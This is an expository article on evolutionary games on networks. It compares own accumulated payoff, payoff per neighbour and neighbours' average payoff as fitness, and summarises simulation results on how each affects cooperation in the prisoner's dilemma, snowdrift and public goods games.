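# Own Payoff and Neighbours' Average Payoff as Fitness in Evolutionary Games on Networks

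## Background: games, networks and imitation

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain conflicts between animals, and economists, sociologists and physicists have since adopted it. Each player has a strategy, earns a payoff from its encounters, and occasionally switches to the strategy of a player who has done better, without reasoning about the choice. The switch can represent inheritance, where successful individuals leave more offspring, or people imitating one another.

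On a network, each player meets only the players linked to it. Most research on such networks examines whether cooperation can last even though every individual would gain by exploiting its neighbours. The answer depends on what counts as "doing better". Most models count only a player's own payoff, while the models of interest here also count a share of its neighbours' payoffs.

### Two versions of the prisoner's dilemma

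In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, use the familiar payoffs, in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the partner does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both players defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have paid them 3 each.

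Simulations with four separate payoffs are unwieldy, so research on networks mostly uses two simpler games. In the simplified lattice game, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, a defector who meets a cooperator gets a temptation payoff T slightly above 1, and all other payoffs are 0. In the donation game, a cooperator bears a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b, while a defector does neither.

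| Game | Player's own move | Payoff against a cooperator | Payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified lattice game | cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| | defect | T | 0 |
| Donation game | cooperate | b − c | −c |
| | defect | b | 0 |

In the lattice game with T = 1.05, a player with four neighbours, three of them cooperators, earns 3 by cooperating and 3 × 1.05 = 3.15 by defecting. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, the same player earns 3 × 5 − 4 × 1 = 11 by cooperating and 3 × 5 = 15 by defecting.

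In the donation game, defecting saves c per partner whether the partner cooperates or defects, whereas in the lattice game it gains T − 1 against a cooperator and nothing against another defector. Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, therefore call the lattice game by its common name, the "weak prisoner's dilemma". Leaving out a penalty for cooperating with a defector seems harmless, since the spatial game behaves in qualitatively the same way when the penalty is small, according to Szabó and Fáth's 2007 review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Many papers, including that review, write b for the temptation, which can be confused with the benefit in the donation game.

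In a well-mixed population, where there is no network and everyone meets random partners, cooperators disappear in both games. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator in the lattice game earns x per encounter on average and a defector earns xT. In the donation game, the averages are xb − c and xb. Defectors therefore earn more as long as any cooperators remain, and imitation favours defection at every step.

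### One round and one copying step

The players occupy a square lattice, a grid on which each player has four neighbours, to the north, east, south and west. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so no player is on a border. In each round, every player plays one game with each neighbour, using the same strategy against all four. Its accumulated payoff, P, is the sum of its payoffs from these games.

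If everyone cooperates except one player, and T is 1.05, the defector exploits four cooperators and accumulates 4 × 1.05 = 4.2. Each of its neighbours has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting one, and accumulates 3. All the other cooperators accumulate 4, so the defector has the highest payoff.

Copying comes next. The computer picks a player i at random, and then one of its neighbours, j, also at random. Player i adopts the strategy of j with probability

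1 / (1 + exp[(f_i − f_j)/K]),

where f is fitness, the score that the players compare, and K is the noise. In the standard model f is simply P. The formula has the name Fermi rule because the same curve appears in Enrico Fermi's statistics of electrons. Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, brought it to this game in 1998, and it has been the workhorse of the field ever since. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. If j is far ahead the probability is close to 1, and if j is far behind it is close to 0.

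With K = 0.1, a cooperator next to the lone defector compares its payoff of 3 with the defector's 4.2. The exponent is (3 − 4.2)/0.1 = −12, and the cooperator copies the defector with a probability above 0.9999. Once it does, there are two defectors side by side, each with three cooperating neighbours and a payoff of 3 × 1.05 = 3.15. A cooperator beside either of them still has 3. The exponent is now (3 − 3.15)/0.1 = −1.5, and the probability that the cooperator copies the defector is 1/(1 + 0.223), or about 82 per cent. A defector that happens to pick this cooperator copies it with a probability of 18 per cent. Copying a lower payoff in this way is a mistake, and K governs how common such mistakes are. At K = 0.4 the same two payoffs give probabilities of 59 and 41 per cent.

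After every change of strategy, the computer recalculates the affected payoffs and picks another player. Researchers measure time in units of N picks, where N is the number of players, so each player gets on average one chance to change strategy per unit.

### Why clusters of cooperators survive

Part of the explanation, as the example shows, is that a defector earns less when its neighbours copy it. If a third defector joins the row, the one in the middle has only two cooperators left to exploit and accumulates 2.1. The cooperators next to it have 3, so it is almost certain to switch back if it picks one of them. Szabó and Tőke observed the same effect in their simulations, where rare defectors form small groups that drift across the lattice because each new defector lowers the payoff of the one it copied.

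Cooperators also do well in each other's company. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed this in 1992 with the model that started the field. As Szabó and Fáth describe it, players on a square lattice summed their payoffs from the simplified game, and then each adopted the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood, itself included. All players updated at once, with no randomness. In most runs, each player had eight neighbours, including the four on the diagonals.

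In that model, whether a straight front between cooperators and defectors moves depends on T. (Nowak and May often let players play against themselves as well, but the scores here exclude self-play.) A cooperator at the front has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5, while the defector opposite has three and scores 3T. When T is below 5/3, the defector's best-scoring neighbour is a cooperator, so the front moves into the defectors' territory. When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the defectors at the edge outscore the cooperators facing them, but the front stands still because those cooperators also have neighbours in the row behind them that score 8. Defectors advance along a straight front only when T is above 8/3. A lone cooperator scores nothing and vanishes at once. To survive, cooperators have to form compact blocks, where what they score from one another makes up for their losses at the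 edge. Biologists call this effect network reciprocity.

This effect is fragile, and the Fermi rule makes it more so. With four neighbours, T = 1.05 and a straight front, a cooperator at the front scores 3 and the defector opposite scores 1.05, so the defector converts almost for certain if it picks that cooperator. But under the Fermi rule players change one at a time, so the convert has only one cooperating neighbour and scores 1. The defectors on either side of it each touch two cooperators and score 2.1, and the convert will very probably copy one of them and defect again. EvoLudo's interactive tutorial *Evolutionary kaleidoscopes* also shows that clusters can grow along straight edges but are vulnerable at corners and along ragged edges. Szabó and Fáth give irregular fronts as the reason cooperators tolerate much less temptation when players update one by one than when they all update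 together.

### What the simulations measure

A typical simulation starts with cooperators and defectors scattered at random. It runs until the effects of the random start have worn off, then records the share of cooperators, averaged over a long period. Repeating this for different values of T gives a curve that falls as T rises, and the value of T at which the curve reaches zero is the extinction threshold. Most claims that a change to the model "promotes cooperation" mean that it raises the share of cooperators at the same T or raises the extinction threshold.

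In the plain model with four neighbours and K = 0.4, Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators die out at T = 1.0728, so a defector needs to earn only about 7 per cent more than a mutual cooperator for cooperation to collapse. This threshold changes with K but stays close to 1 on this lattice. For the donation game, Hauert and Szabó divide all payoffs by b, which leaves the ratio c/b as the only parameter. They find that at K = 0.1 cooperators survive only while c/b is below 0.0211, which means the benefit must be more than about 47 times the cost.

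Measuring thresholds this precisely takes a lot of computing. The share of cooperators falls continuously to zero at the threshold, ever more steeply, roughly as the distance to the threshold raised to the power 0.58. Close to the threshold, the few remaining cooperators live in scattered colonies that move, merge, split and sometimes vanish. On a small lattice, the last colony can easily die out by chance even where cooperation could have persisted, so the simulation puts the threshold too low. Hauert and Szabó recommend lattices more than a thousand players wide, and over a million time units, for measurements in this region. Thresholds from much smaller simulations may be off in the third decimal place, but this is no reason to doubt large differences between models.

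Mathematicians who want formulas rather than simulations usually assume weak selection, the limit in which payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, write fitness as 1 + w × payoff and let w approach zero. A very large K in the Fermi rule has the same effect. Copying is then almost random, so exact thresholds can be calculated.

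Under weak selection, a finite population soon ends up all cooperating or all defecting, so the average share of cooperators over time is not very informative. In *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) describe the usual alternative, which starts with one cooperator placed at random among N − 1 defectors. If payoffs had no influence, the cooperator's strategy would take over the whole population with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the actual probability is higher. A threshold based on this comparison measures something different from an extinction threshold found in simulation, and the two can differ widely for the same network.

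### Playing, scoring and copying

A round of the model consists of three operations: playing, scoring and copying. In playing, the links of the network determine who meets whom, and the game determines the payoff from each meeting. Scoring then uses the results of the games to give each player a single number, its fitness. In copying, the links determine whose fitness a player compares with its own and whose strategy it may adopt. The three operations are easy to confuse in the standard model because the same links are used for playing and copying, and fitness is simply the accumulated payoff.

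Hauert and Szabó kept the game, the scoring and the copying formula unchanged but had players copy from different neighbours than those they play against. Each player plays the donation game with its four nearest neighbours and copies only from its four diagonal ones. This divides the lattice like a chessboard, with black squares playing only against white ones and each colour copying only from its own. Although the rules treat both colours alike, when the cost of cooperating is low enough, one colour settles at a higher level of cooperation than the other. In the extreme case, all players of one colour cooperate and all players of the other defect.

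Changes to the score can matter just as much, even when they look minor. Szabó and Tőke followed Nowak and May in letting each player also play one game against itself, which adds 1 to every cooperator's score and 0 to every defector's. With four neighbours and K = 0.5, cooperators in their model survive up to T = 1.664, compared with 1.073 at K = 0.4 without self-play. The gap is too large to come from the slightly different noise, but the constant bonus for cooperators can explain it. A reader who compared the two thresholds without knowing about the bonus would greatly overestimate how much the lattice helps cooperators.

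Programmers who build these models must explicitly choose how to score players. *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, a chapter from an online textbook on simulating evolutionary games, lets the user combine any of three scores with any of the available copying rules. The score can be the payoff from a single game with a random neighbour, the average payoff over all neighbours, or the total, which is the accumulated payoff of the standard model.

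Using accumulated payoff as the score is therefore an assumption that neither the game nor the network requires. How natural it is depends on what copying represents. If copying represents reproduction and the payoff is food, there is a clear case for counting what an individual has gathered itself. If copying represents people deciding whom to imitate, the score depends on what they can see of one another's success and what they care about, and each person's own total earnings are only one candidate.

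## Four different quantities called payoff or average payoff

Besides a player's total earnings, researchers have scored players by several kinds of average, and they have called more than one of them the "average payoff". The averages differ in whose payoffs they include and in what they divide by. Four quantities need separate names:

- A player's accumulated payoff, P, is the total that serves as its score in the standard model.
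- Its payoff per neighbour is P/k, where k is its degree, the number of neighbours it has. This is an average over the player's own games. Some authors call it the average payoff, others the normalised or effective payoff.
- Its neighbourhood average payoff, P̄, is the mean of its neighbours' accumulated payoffs. The player's own payoff does not enter.
- A strategy average is the mean accumulated payoff of those neighbours who play one particular strategy. A player wondering whether to defect would look only at the defectors around it. The result is a score for a strategy, as seen from one position in the network.

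### Six players and a hub

Suppose six players play the simplified lattice game with T = 1.2. The hub, H, cooperates and is linked to all the others. V, W and X also cooperate, while Y and Z defect. V is also linked to W, and X to Y. H earns 1 from each of its three cooperating neighbours and nothing from the two defectors, for a total of 3, or 0.6 per neighbour. V, W, X, Y and Z accumulate 2, 2, 1, 2.4 and 1.2 respectively, a mean of 1.72. The three cooperating neighbours average 1.67 and the two defectors 1.8.

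| Player | Neighbours | Accumulated payoff | Payoff per neighbour | Neighbourhood average payoff | Mean of cooperating neighbours | Mean of defecting neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (cooperates) | V, W, X, Y, Z | 3 | 0.6 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.8 |
| V (cooperates) | H, W | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |
| W (cooperates) | H, V | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |
| X (cooperates) | H, Y | 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 2.4 |
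| Y (defects) | H, X | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Z (defects) | H | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3 | 3 | none |

The hub, H, comes first by accumulated payoff, fifth by payoff per neighbour and last by neighbourhood average payoff. Z comes fifth by accumulated payoff but first by neighbourhood average payoff, because its only neighbour is the hub. The strategy averages give yet another ranking. By accumulated payoff, Y is a far more attractive model for H than Z is, but if H judges defection by the mean of 1.8, the two are equally attractive.

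Who copies whom depends on these rankings. With accumulated payoff and K = 0.1, Z has 1.2 and H has 3, so Z is almost certain to copy H if it picks H. With payoff per neighbour, H has 0.6 and Z has 1.2, so H copies Z with a probability of 99.8 per cent. H also copies Z under neighbourhood average payoff. If H compares its own payoff of 3 with the defectors' mean of 1.8, it keeps cooperating.

### When every player has the same number of neighbours

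On the square lattice every player has four neighbours, so payoff per neighbour is always a quarter of accumulated payoff and both give the same ranking of players. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) note in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* that the results are the same up to a constant factor.

Under the Fermi rule, dividing all payoffs by 4 is equivalent to multiplying the noise K by 4, because (P_i − P_j)/K becomes (P_i − P_j)/(4K). A simulation with payoff per neighbour and K = 0.1 is therefore the same as one with accumulated payoff and K = 0.4. With accumulated payoff, the extinction threshold on this lattice is 1.0358 at K = 0.1, which Szolnoki and Perc (2021) use as their baseline in *The self-organizing impact of averaged payoffs on the evolution of cooperation*, and 1.0728 at K = 0.4. A modeller who switched to payoff per neighbour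 and left K at 0.1 would see the threshold rise from 1.0358 to 1.0728, and might mistake this effect of noise for an effect of averaging.

Under weak selection the factor does not affect the thresholds, because it only rescales w, the small number that multiplies payoff. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013) make this point for two-player games in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*. It also holds for games in which groups share a common pot, according to *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024).

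Even on a lattice, neighbourhood average payoff can rank players differently from accumulated payoff and payoff per neighbour. In the earlier example of a lone defector among cooperators, the defector accumulates 4.2 and each of its neighbours 3, so it also leads per neighbour, by 1.05 to 0.75. But the defector is behind on neighbourhood average payoff, because its four neighbours average 3, while the neighbours of a cooperator beside it accumulate 4.2, 4, 4 and 4, a mean of 4.05.

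### Hubs make the difference large

Researchers who want players to have unequal numbers of neighbours usually choose scale-free networks, in which most players have few links and a few hubs have very many. In 2005 Santos and Pacheco reported that cooperation does far better on these networks than on lattices. They scored players by accumulated payoff, which lets a hub earn much more than its neighbours. The neighbours copy a cooperating hub, and each new cooperator raises the hub's payoff further. They also copy a defecting hub, but this leaves it fewer cooperators to exploit. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) gives the example of a run with T = 1.5 in which the last defecting hub switched to cooperating after about 16,000 time units, and the defectors around it soon followed.

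To test how much the choice of score matters, they gave each player a mixture of accumulated payoff P and payoff per link P/k, equal to αP + (1 − α)P/k. Unlike the weighted rule built on P̄, this mixture doesn't include neighbours' payoffs. The networks had between 5,000 and 50,000 players with four links on average. At α = 1, cooperators dominated for all T from 1 to 2. Cooperation declined steadily as α fell, and at α = 0 it practically disappeared above T = 1.2, much as it does when everyone has the same number of neighbours.

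Hubs were the last to give up cooperation as α fell, because even a small weight on accumulated payoff gives them much higher scores. At α = 0.1, a hub with 100 cooperating neighbours scores 10 + 0.9 = 10.9, while a player with two cooperating neighbours scores 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. For every α above 0, strategies spread mainly from players with many links to players with few, but near 0, cooperating hubs lost their strategy to defectors too often to spread it reliably. At α = 0 the flow reversed, and only players with few links passed on their strategies.

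In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) tested whether cooperation could emerge under each score. Their simulations began with 5,000 defectors, whereas most earlier ones had begun with half the players cooperating. A player who picked a higher-scoring neighbour copied it with a probability proportional to the difference in scores. After each copying attempt, one random player switched strategy with a probability of 0.005, or about 25 switches per time unit, and the first cooperators could arise only from these mutations. They varied T from 1.1 to 2.0 and the mean degree from 4 to 16.

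Accumulated payoff produced much more cooperation than payoff per neighbour, but the gap narrowed as the mean degree rose, because extra links reduced cooperation under accumulated payoff and increased it under payoff per neighbour. Ichinose and Sayama explain both trends by considering a new cooperator among defectors. Having few links helps it under accumulated payoff because it meets fewer defectors, while having more links helps it under payoff per neighbour because it is more likely to be linked to another of the rare cooperators. The mean degree mattered less when half the players cooperated at the start.

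They also recorded who copied whom at a mean degree of 8 and T = 1.2 during the first 500 time units, which cover the whole invasion. With payoff per neighbour, strategies passed only from players with fewer links to players with more, as Szolnoki and colleagues found at α = 0. The comparison is less informative for the donation game with c set to b − 1, because cooperation fell sharply under both scores and the pattern from the simplified game appeared only around b = 1.1, where the benefit is 11 times the cost.

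### Why dividing by the number of neighbours can hurt cooperation

Maciejewski and colleagues trace the effect to the games that players are actually playing. Their example is the star, a hub linked to N leaves that have no other links. Suppose N = 10, b = 5 and c = 1 in the donation game. If the score is payoff per neighbour, a cooperating hub adds 5 to each leaf's score and lowers its own by 0.1 per leaf. A cooperating leaf lowers its own score by 1 and adds only 0.5 to the hub's. Ten of the eleven players therefore face a game in which cooperating costs more than it gives. With accumulated payoff, cooperating with a neighbour costs any player 1 and gives the neighbour 5.

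In calculations for a very large star under weak selection, a population switches from all defecting to all cooperating more readily than the reverse if fitness is accumulated payoff and the benefit is more than 3 times the cost. If fitness is payoff per neighbour, this does not happen at any ratio of benefit to cost.

Division by degree can also be part of the game itself. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, consider cooperators who pay c once and split a single benefit b among their neighbours. On a lattice this only rescales b and c. On the star above, with everyone cooperating, each leaf gives its whole benefit to the hub, which gets 10 × 5 − 1 = 49, while each leaf gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If cooperators instead paid c per neighbour to give each one b, and payoffs were averaged over neighbours, all eleven players would get 4. Dividing by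 the giver's degree and dividing by the receiver's therefore produce very different payoff distributions on networks where degree varies.

### Is accumulated payoff the better choice?

Luthi and colleagues find accumulated payoff more logical where degrees differ, because it reflects that some people have managed to make and keep more contacts. They also give two reasons for using payoff per neighbour, that someone with many contacts probably meets each of them less often and that keeping up a contact may take effort.

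Accumulated payoff has a technical weakness, however. Adding the same constant to every payoff in a game changes neither the choice between strategies nor the outcome in a well-mixed population. But on a network, a player with k neighbours receives the constant k times. If every payoff in the six-player example falls by 1, H drops from 3 to −2 and Z from 1.2 to 0.2, so the hub moves from first place to last.

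Luthi and colleagues tested the size of this effect on networks of 4,900 players in the Hawk–Dove game, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. Lowering all payoffs by 1 made scale-free networks worse for cooperation than a lattice. A cost for taking part in each game acts in the same way, as Masuda (2007) concluded in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*. To correct for this, Luthi and colleagues subtract from each payoff the amount a player could guarantee itself by playing safe. In the simplified lattice game that amount is 0, so the corrected score equals the accumulated payoff and the hubs keep their advantage. In other prisoner's dilemmas the corrected score still supported cooperation on scale-free networks, though less than accumulated payoff did.

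Maciejewski and colleagues prefer accumulated payoff for comparing networks because everyone then plays the same game. They concede that it assumes a hub can play many more games than others in the same time. When they let games and copying occur at random moments, scale-free networks had a clear advantage over lattices if copying was frequent, but the advantage almost vanished if players played many games between copying attempts.

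Cooperation can survive with payoff per neighbour. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, simulated 100 players who could make and break links, and who dropped links between a cooperator and a defector much faster than links between two cooperators. Cooperation survived under both scores when links changed quickly and enough players cooperated at the start, though it was slightly harder to maintain with payoff per neighbour. Cooperation generally failed under a reproduction rule that also disfavours it on fixed networks.

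*Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury, September 2026) reports cases where payoff per neighbour was the better score for cooperation. Each link has a weight for how often the two players meet, and a player's score is their average payoff per meeting. Players with higher scores, compared across the whole population, reproduce more often, and each offspring replaces one of its parent's neighbours. On a path of six players with link weights 1,000,000, 100, 1, 100 and 1,000,000, weak selection favours cooperation once b/c exceeds about 1.064.

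With accumulated payoff, the same path has no threshold, because a larger benefit hurts cooperators. Chowdhury found this reversal on all five weighted networks tested, with the first mutant placed at random. A player's accumulated payoff is its average payoff multiplied by the total weight of its links. On the path, that total is smallest for the two middle players, whose strategies last longest and hold the cooperating groups together.

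Even this result depends on where mutants appear. If they arise among newborn offspring instead, accumulated payoff allows cooperation on a ring of four players when b/c exceeds about 1.405. Chowdhury concludes that a model has to specify both how it counts payoffs and how mutants enter. Which of the two scores favours cooperation also depends on the network. Accumulated payoff does so on the star and on ordinary scale-free networks, and payoff per neighbour does so on these weighted networks.

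### Judging a strategy by several of its players

Szolnoki and Perc argue that a player who decides whether to copy a neighbour by looking at that neighbour's payoff may be deceived. They mention animals that bluff to avoid fights or win mates, and people whose clothes suggest more success than they have had. A careful learner would therefore check how others with the neighbour's strategy are doing.

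In their model, player x considers copying player y and compares its own accumulated payoff with

qΠ_av + (1 − q)Π_y,

where Π_y is the accumulated payoff of y, and Π_av is the mean accumulated payoff of the players within a given number of steps of x who use the same strategy as y. With one step, Π_av is the strategy average in the six-player example. The weight q runs from 0, the standard model, to 1, where only the average counts.

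The simulations used up to 160,000 players on the square lattice with K = 0.1. At q = 0, cooperators die out at T = 1.0358. When x looked two steps away, which takes in 12 players, and q was close to 1, cooperators did not die out until T was above 1.5. At q = 0.2, cooperation rose as x looked farther, but taking in 180 players gave almost the same result as taking in more than 3,000.

A defector that has pushed one step into a region of cooperators, from a straight front with only defectors behind it, shows why. With T = 1.1, it accumulates 3.3 from its three cooperating neighbours, while the cooperator directly ahead of it accumulates 3. In the standard model, if that cooperator picks the defector for comparison, it copies it with a probability of 95 per cent. If the comparison extends two steps, it also includes the defector behind the first one, which has only defectors for neighbours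 and earns nothing. The average is then 1.65, and at q = 1 the cooperator stays as it is. The same method makes cooperators look good, since those inside a cooperating region accumulate 4.

In a simulation with T = 1.1, a belt of defectors across a field of cooperators took over the whole lattice within about 300 time units under the standard rule. At q = 1, with players looking three steps away, the belt shrank but defectors did not disappear. Once defectors are few and scattered, each has cooperators to exploit, so their average payoff rises and copying them becomes attractive again. The population settles into a mixture that limits the size of defector clusters.

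Szolnoki and Perc also let the learner sample random players from the whole population instead of nearby ones, and cooperation did even better on the lattice. At T = 1.3 and q = 0.5, sampling 12 nearby players led to universal defection, while sampling 12 random ones kept cooperation stable. On a random network where everyone has four neighbours, the two kinds of sample worked equally well, and cooperators could survive even at T = 2.

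These simulations do not test whether the rule would protect learners from deception, because every payoff in them is true. Cooperation gains because the average includes the low payoffs of defectors who have run out of cooperators to exploit, while a comparison with one successful defector leaves those out.

The strategy average also has a different role from neighbourhood average payoff. Szolnoki and Perc stress that their learner wants to know how well a particular strategy does, not how well the neighbourhood does in general. They average over players around the learner and use the result to replace part of the model player's payoff, leaving the learner's own payoff unchanged. Neighbourhood average payoff becomes part of each player's own fitness, so a comparison between two players involves two averages, each taken over one player's neighbours, whatever their strategy.

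Wang, Du and colleagues (2011) used that quantity in *Integrating neighborhoods in the evaluation of fitness promotes cooperation*, where a player's environment is the average payoff of all its neighbours. From here on, "neighbourhood average payoff" means only this:

P̄_i = (1/k_i) × (the sum of P_j over all neighbours j of player i).

The P_j are accumulated payoffs, not payoffs per neighbour. Every neighbour counts equally, whatever its strategy or degree, and the sum excludes player i's own payoff.

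## The weighted fitness rule and what simulations found

Wang, Du and colleagues gave each player a score somewhere between its own accumulated payoff and its neighbourhood average payoff:

f = (1 − u)P + uP̄.

The weight u runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the score is the accumulated payoff of the standard model, and at 1 it depends only on the neighbours' payoffs. The rule changes only how players are scored, not whom they play or copy.

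The formula does not itself favour cooperators. In the six-player example, the cooperating hub H accumulates 3 and its neighbours average 1.72, while the defector Z accumulates 1.2 and its only neighbour, H, has 3. At u = 0.2, H scores 2.74 and Z scores 1.56. At u = 0.6, H scores 2.23 and Z scores 2.28, because Z gets credit for the earnings of H, which it exploits. At K = 0.1, H would then copy Z with a probability of 62 per cent if it picked Z. If the rule helps cooperation, the reason must be where cooperators and defectors usually stand. On a lattice, cooperators at the edge of a cluster tend to have richer neighbours than the defectors facing them do.

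### Simulations on the square lattice

Wang, Du and colleagues tested the rule on a square lattice of 100 × 100 players with K = 0.1. Each player began as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability and played the simplified lattice game with its neighbours, and then all players updated their strategies simultaneously. T ranged from 1 to 2. Above 2, a defector and a cooperator would together earn more than two cooperators, which the usual definition of the prisoner's dilemma rules out. The researchers averaged the share of cooperators over 10,000 time steps and up to 20 runs.

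At T = 1.2 and u = 0, defectors took over the whole lattice, as expected, since cooperators in the plain model die out at about T = 1.04 when players update one by one. At u = 0.2, a small number of cooperators survived in compact clusters. At u = 0.4 they outnumbered the defectors, and at u = 0.6 no defectors were left.

The share of cooperators fell as T rose at every weight u, and a larger u always led to more cooperation. When u exceeded 0.8, defectors died out even at T = 2.

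A lattice of this size is too small to measure a threshold precisely, but the effect is too large for that to matter. Noise is a more serious concern, because mixing in an average can bring neighbouring players' scores closer together, which has a similar effect to raising K. But the plain model's threshold stays close to 1 at every K, so extra noise alone cannot explain cooperation at T = 2.

### Other neighbourhoods and networks

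The extinction threshold rose with the weight u for every neighbourhood size that Wang, Du and colleagues tried. When u was small, cooperators survived the highest temptation with an intermediate number of neighbours, as in the plain model. When u was larger, they survived the highest temptation in the smallest neighbourhoods.

Cooperation also increased with u on two other networks. One was a small-world network, made by redirecting 10 per cent of the links in a regular lattice to random players. The other was a random regular network, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours but the links are otherwise random.

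Neither network has large hubs, so these checks do not cover the case where accumulated payoff and neighbourhood average payoff differ most. Scale-free networks have many players like Z, who have only a few neighbours, one of them a rich hub. These players would gain a lot from a high u whether they cooperate or defect, and the lattice result may not carry over.

### The snowdrift game and the public goods game

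The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck behind the same pile of snow, each of whom can shovel or stay in the car. *Stability analysis of multiplayer games on adaptive simplicial complexes* (2021) gives the general form, in which cooperators split the cost of a task and everyone gets the benefit as long as somebody does it. Suppose getting home is worth 3 and clearing the road costs 2. If both drivers shovel, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If only one does, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get 0. Each driver therefore does better to shovel when the other won't, and to stay in the car when the other will.

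Researchers usually rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1. A defector then gets 1 + r from a cooperator, the cooperator gets 1 − r, and two defectors get 0. The parameter r, between 0 and 1, measures the cost of the task relative to its benefit, and is 0.5 in the example. In a well-mixed population where a share x cooperates, a cooperator earns x + (1 − x)(1 − r) on average and a defector earns x(1 + r). These averages are equal at x = 1 − r, so cooperators persist unless r is 1.

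Lattices help cooperation less in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma, and often reduce it. Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that cooperators in the spatial snowdrift game form thin filaments instead of compact blocks, because a player gets a higher payoff by doing the opposite of its neighbours. Wang, Du and colleagues found that a higher u still increased cooperation in this game.

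The public goods game replaces pairs with groups. On the square lattice, each player belongs to five groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its neighbours. In every group, a cooperator puts 1 into a common pot and a defector puts in nothing. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and all five members share it equally. If the factor is 3, each contribution of 1 gives every member 3/5 = 0.6, so the contributor loses 0.4 and the other four gain 0.6 each. This fraction, here 0.6, is the return. When it is below 1, each player earns more by contributing nothing.

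*Interdependent network reciprocity in evolutionary games* (Wang, Szolnoki and Perc, 2013) reports that when fitness is accumulated payoff and K = 0.5, cooperators on the lattice survive only if the return is at least 0.748. In simulations by Wang, Du and colleagues, raising u also increased cooperation in the public goods game.

### A rule that favours the larger payoff

Wang, Murks and colleagues (2011), in *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas*, mixed the same two payoffs in a different way. Their rule first checks which of P and P̄ is larger for a given player. The larger one gets a weight of 0.5 + v and the smaller one 0.5 − v, where the preference parameter v runs from 0 to 0.5. If P is larger, the score is

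(0.5 + v)P + (0.5 − v)P̄ = (P + P̄)/2 + v(P − P̄).

If P̄ is larger, the last bracket becomes P̄ − P. A single formula covers both cases:

f = (P + P̄)/2 + v|P − P̄|.

At v = 0 every player's score is the mean of P and P̄, and at v = 0.5 it is the larger of the two. In the six-player example, H scores 2.36 and Z scores 2.1 at v = 0. At v = 0.5 both score 3, H because of its own payoff and Z because of the hub's.

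The simulations used lattices of up to 400 × 400 players, who updated one at a time with K = 0.1. At T = 1.45 and v = 0.5, cooperators died out. At v = 0.4, a few small clusters of cooperators survived, and these became larger and more common as v fell towards 0. At v = 0, the number of cooperators first fell somewhat, because scattered cooperators are easy to exploit, and then recovered until they were about as numerous as the defectors.

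With four neighbours, the extinction threshold fell from 1.82 at v = 0 to 1.42 at v = 0.5, still far above the threshold of about 1.04 for accumulated payoff alone. Players in these simulations updated one at a time, so the large gains in the other 2011 study cannot be due only to updating everyone at once.

The choice of v mattered less as players had more neighbours, and at k = 24 it barely affected the threshold. Wang, Murks and colleagues expected this because larger neighbourhoods make the lattice more like a well-mixed population. When all players are neighbours of one another, P̄ is nearly the same for everyone, and defectors still do better than cooperators at any v.

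Smaller values of v also produced more cooperation in the snowdrift game. But cooperators survived up to higher values of r when players had more neighbours, the opposite of what happened in the prisoner's dilemma. This threshold was most sensitive to v at k = 4. Wang, Murks and colleagues could not find a precise reason for this, but suggest that the lattice's harm to cooperation and the benefit of a small v oppose each other most strongly there.

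### Is equal weight best?

Wang, Murks and colleagues conclude that cooperation does best when a player's own payoff and the neighbours' average count equally. Wang, Du and colleagues find that cooperation kept increasing as u rose well above one half. These results are compatible because v is not a weight on the neighbours' payoffs.

Raising v increases the weight on P̄ for players who earn less than their neighbours and lowers it for players who earn more. A defector exploiting several cooperators earns more than its neighbours, so its own payoff gets more weight as v rises, and at v = 0.5 its fitness is its own payoff alone. With a fixed weight of u = 0.9 on P̄, the same defector's own payoff would have a weight of only 0.1.

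The two rules give the same score at u = 0.5 and v = 0, where every player's fitness is the plain mean of the two payoffs. Raising u moves the score towards P̄ for all players, while raising v moves it towards the larger payoff. No value of v gives every player a weight above one half on P̄, so the simulations with v cannot show that such a weight is too much. Equal weighting is the best setting of the rule with v, but another mixture of the two payoffs does better.

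Jin, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating dominant environment into individual fitness promotes cooperation*, used a third rule, which counted the neighbours' average only when it exceeded the player's own payoff. Otherwise the score was P. They found that cooperation increased with the weight on P̄. At a weight of 1, each player's score is the larger of P and P̄, the same as at v = 0.5. This score is therefore the best setting for cooperation under the third rule but the worst under the rule with v, because the third rule starts from own payoff alone and the rule with v starts from the mean.

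| Score | Setting | Result with four neighbours and K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | u = 0 | cooperators die out at T = 1.04 |
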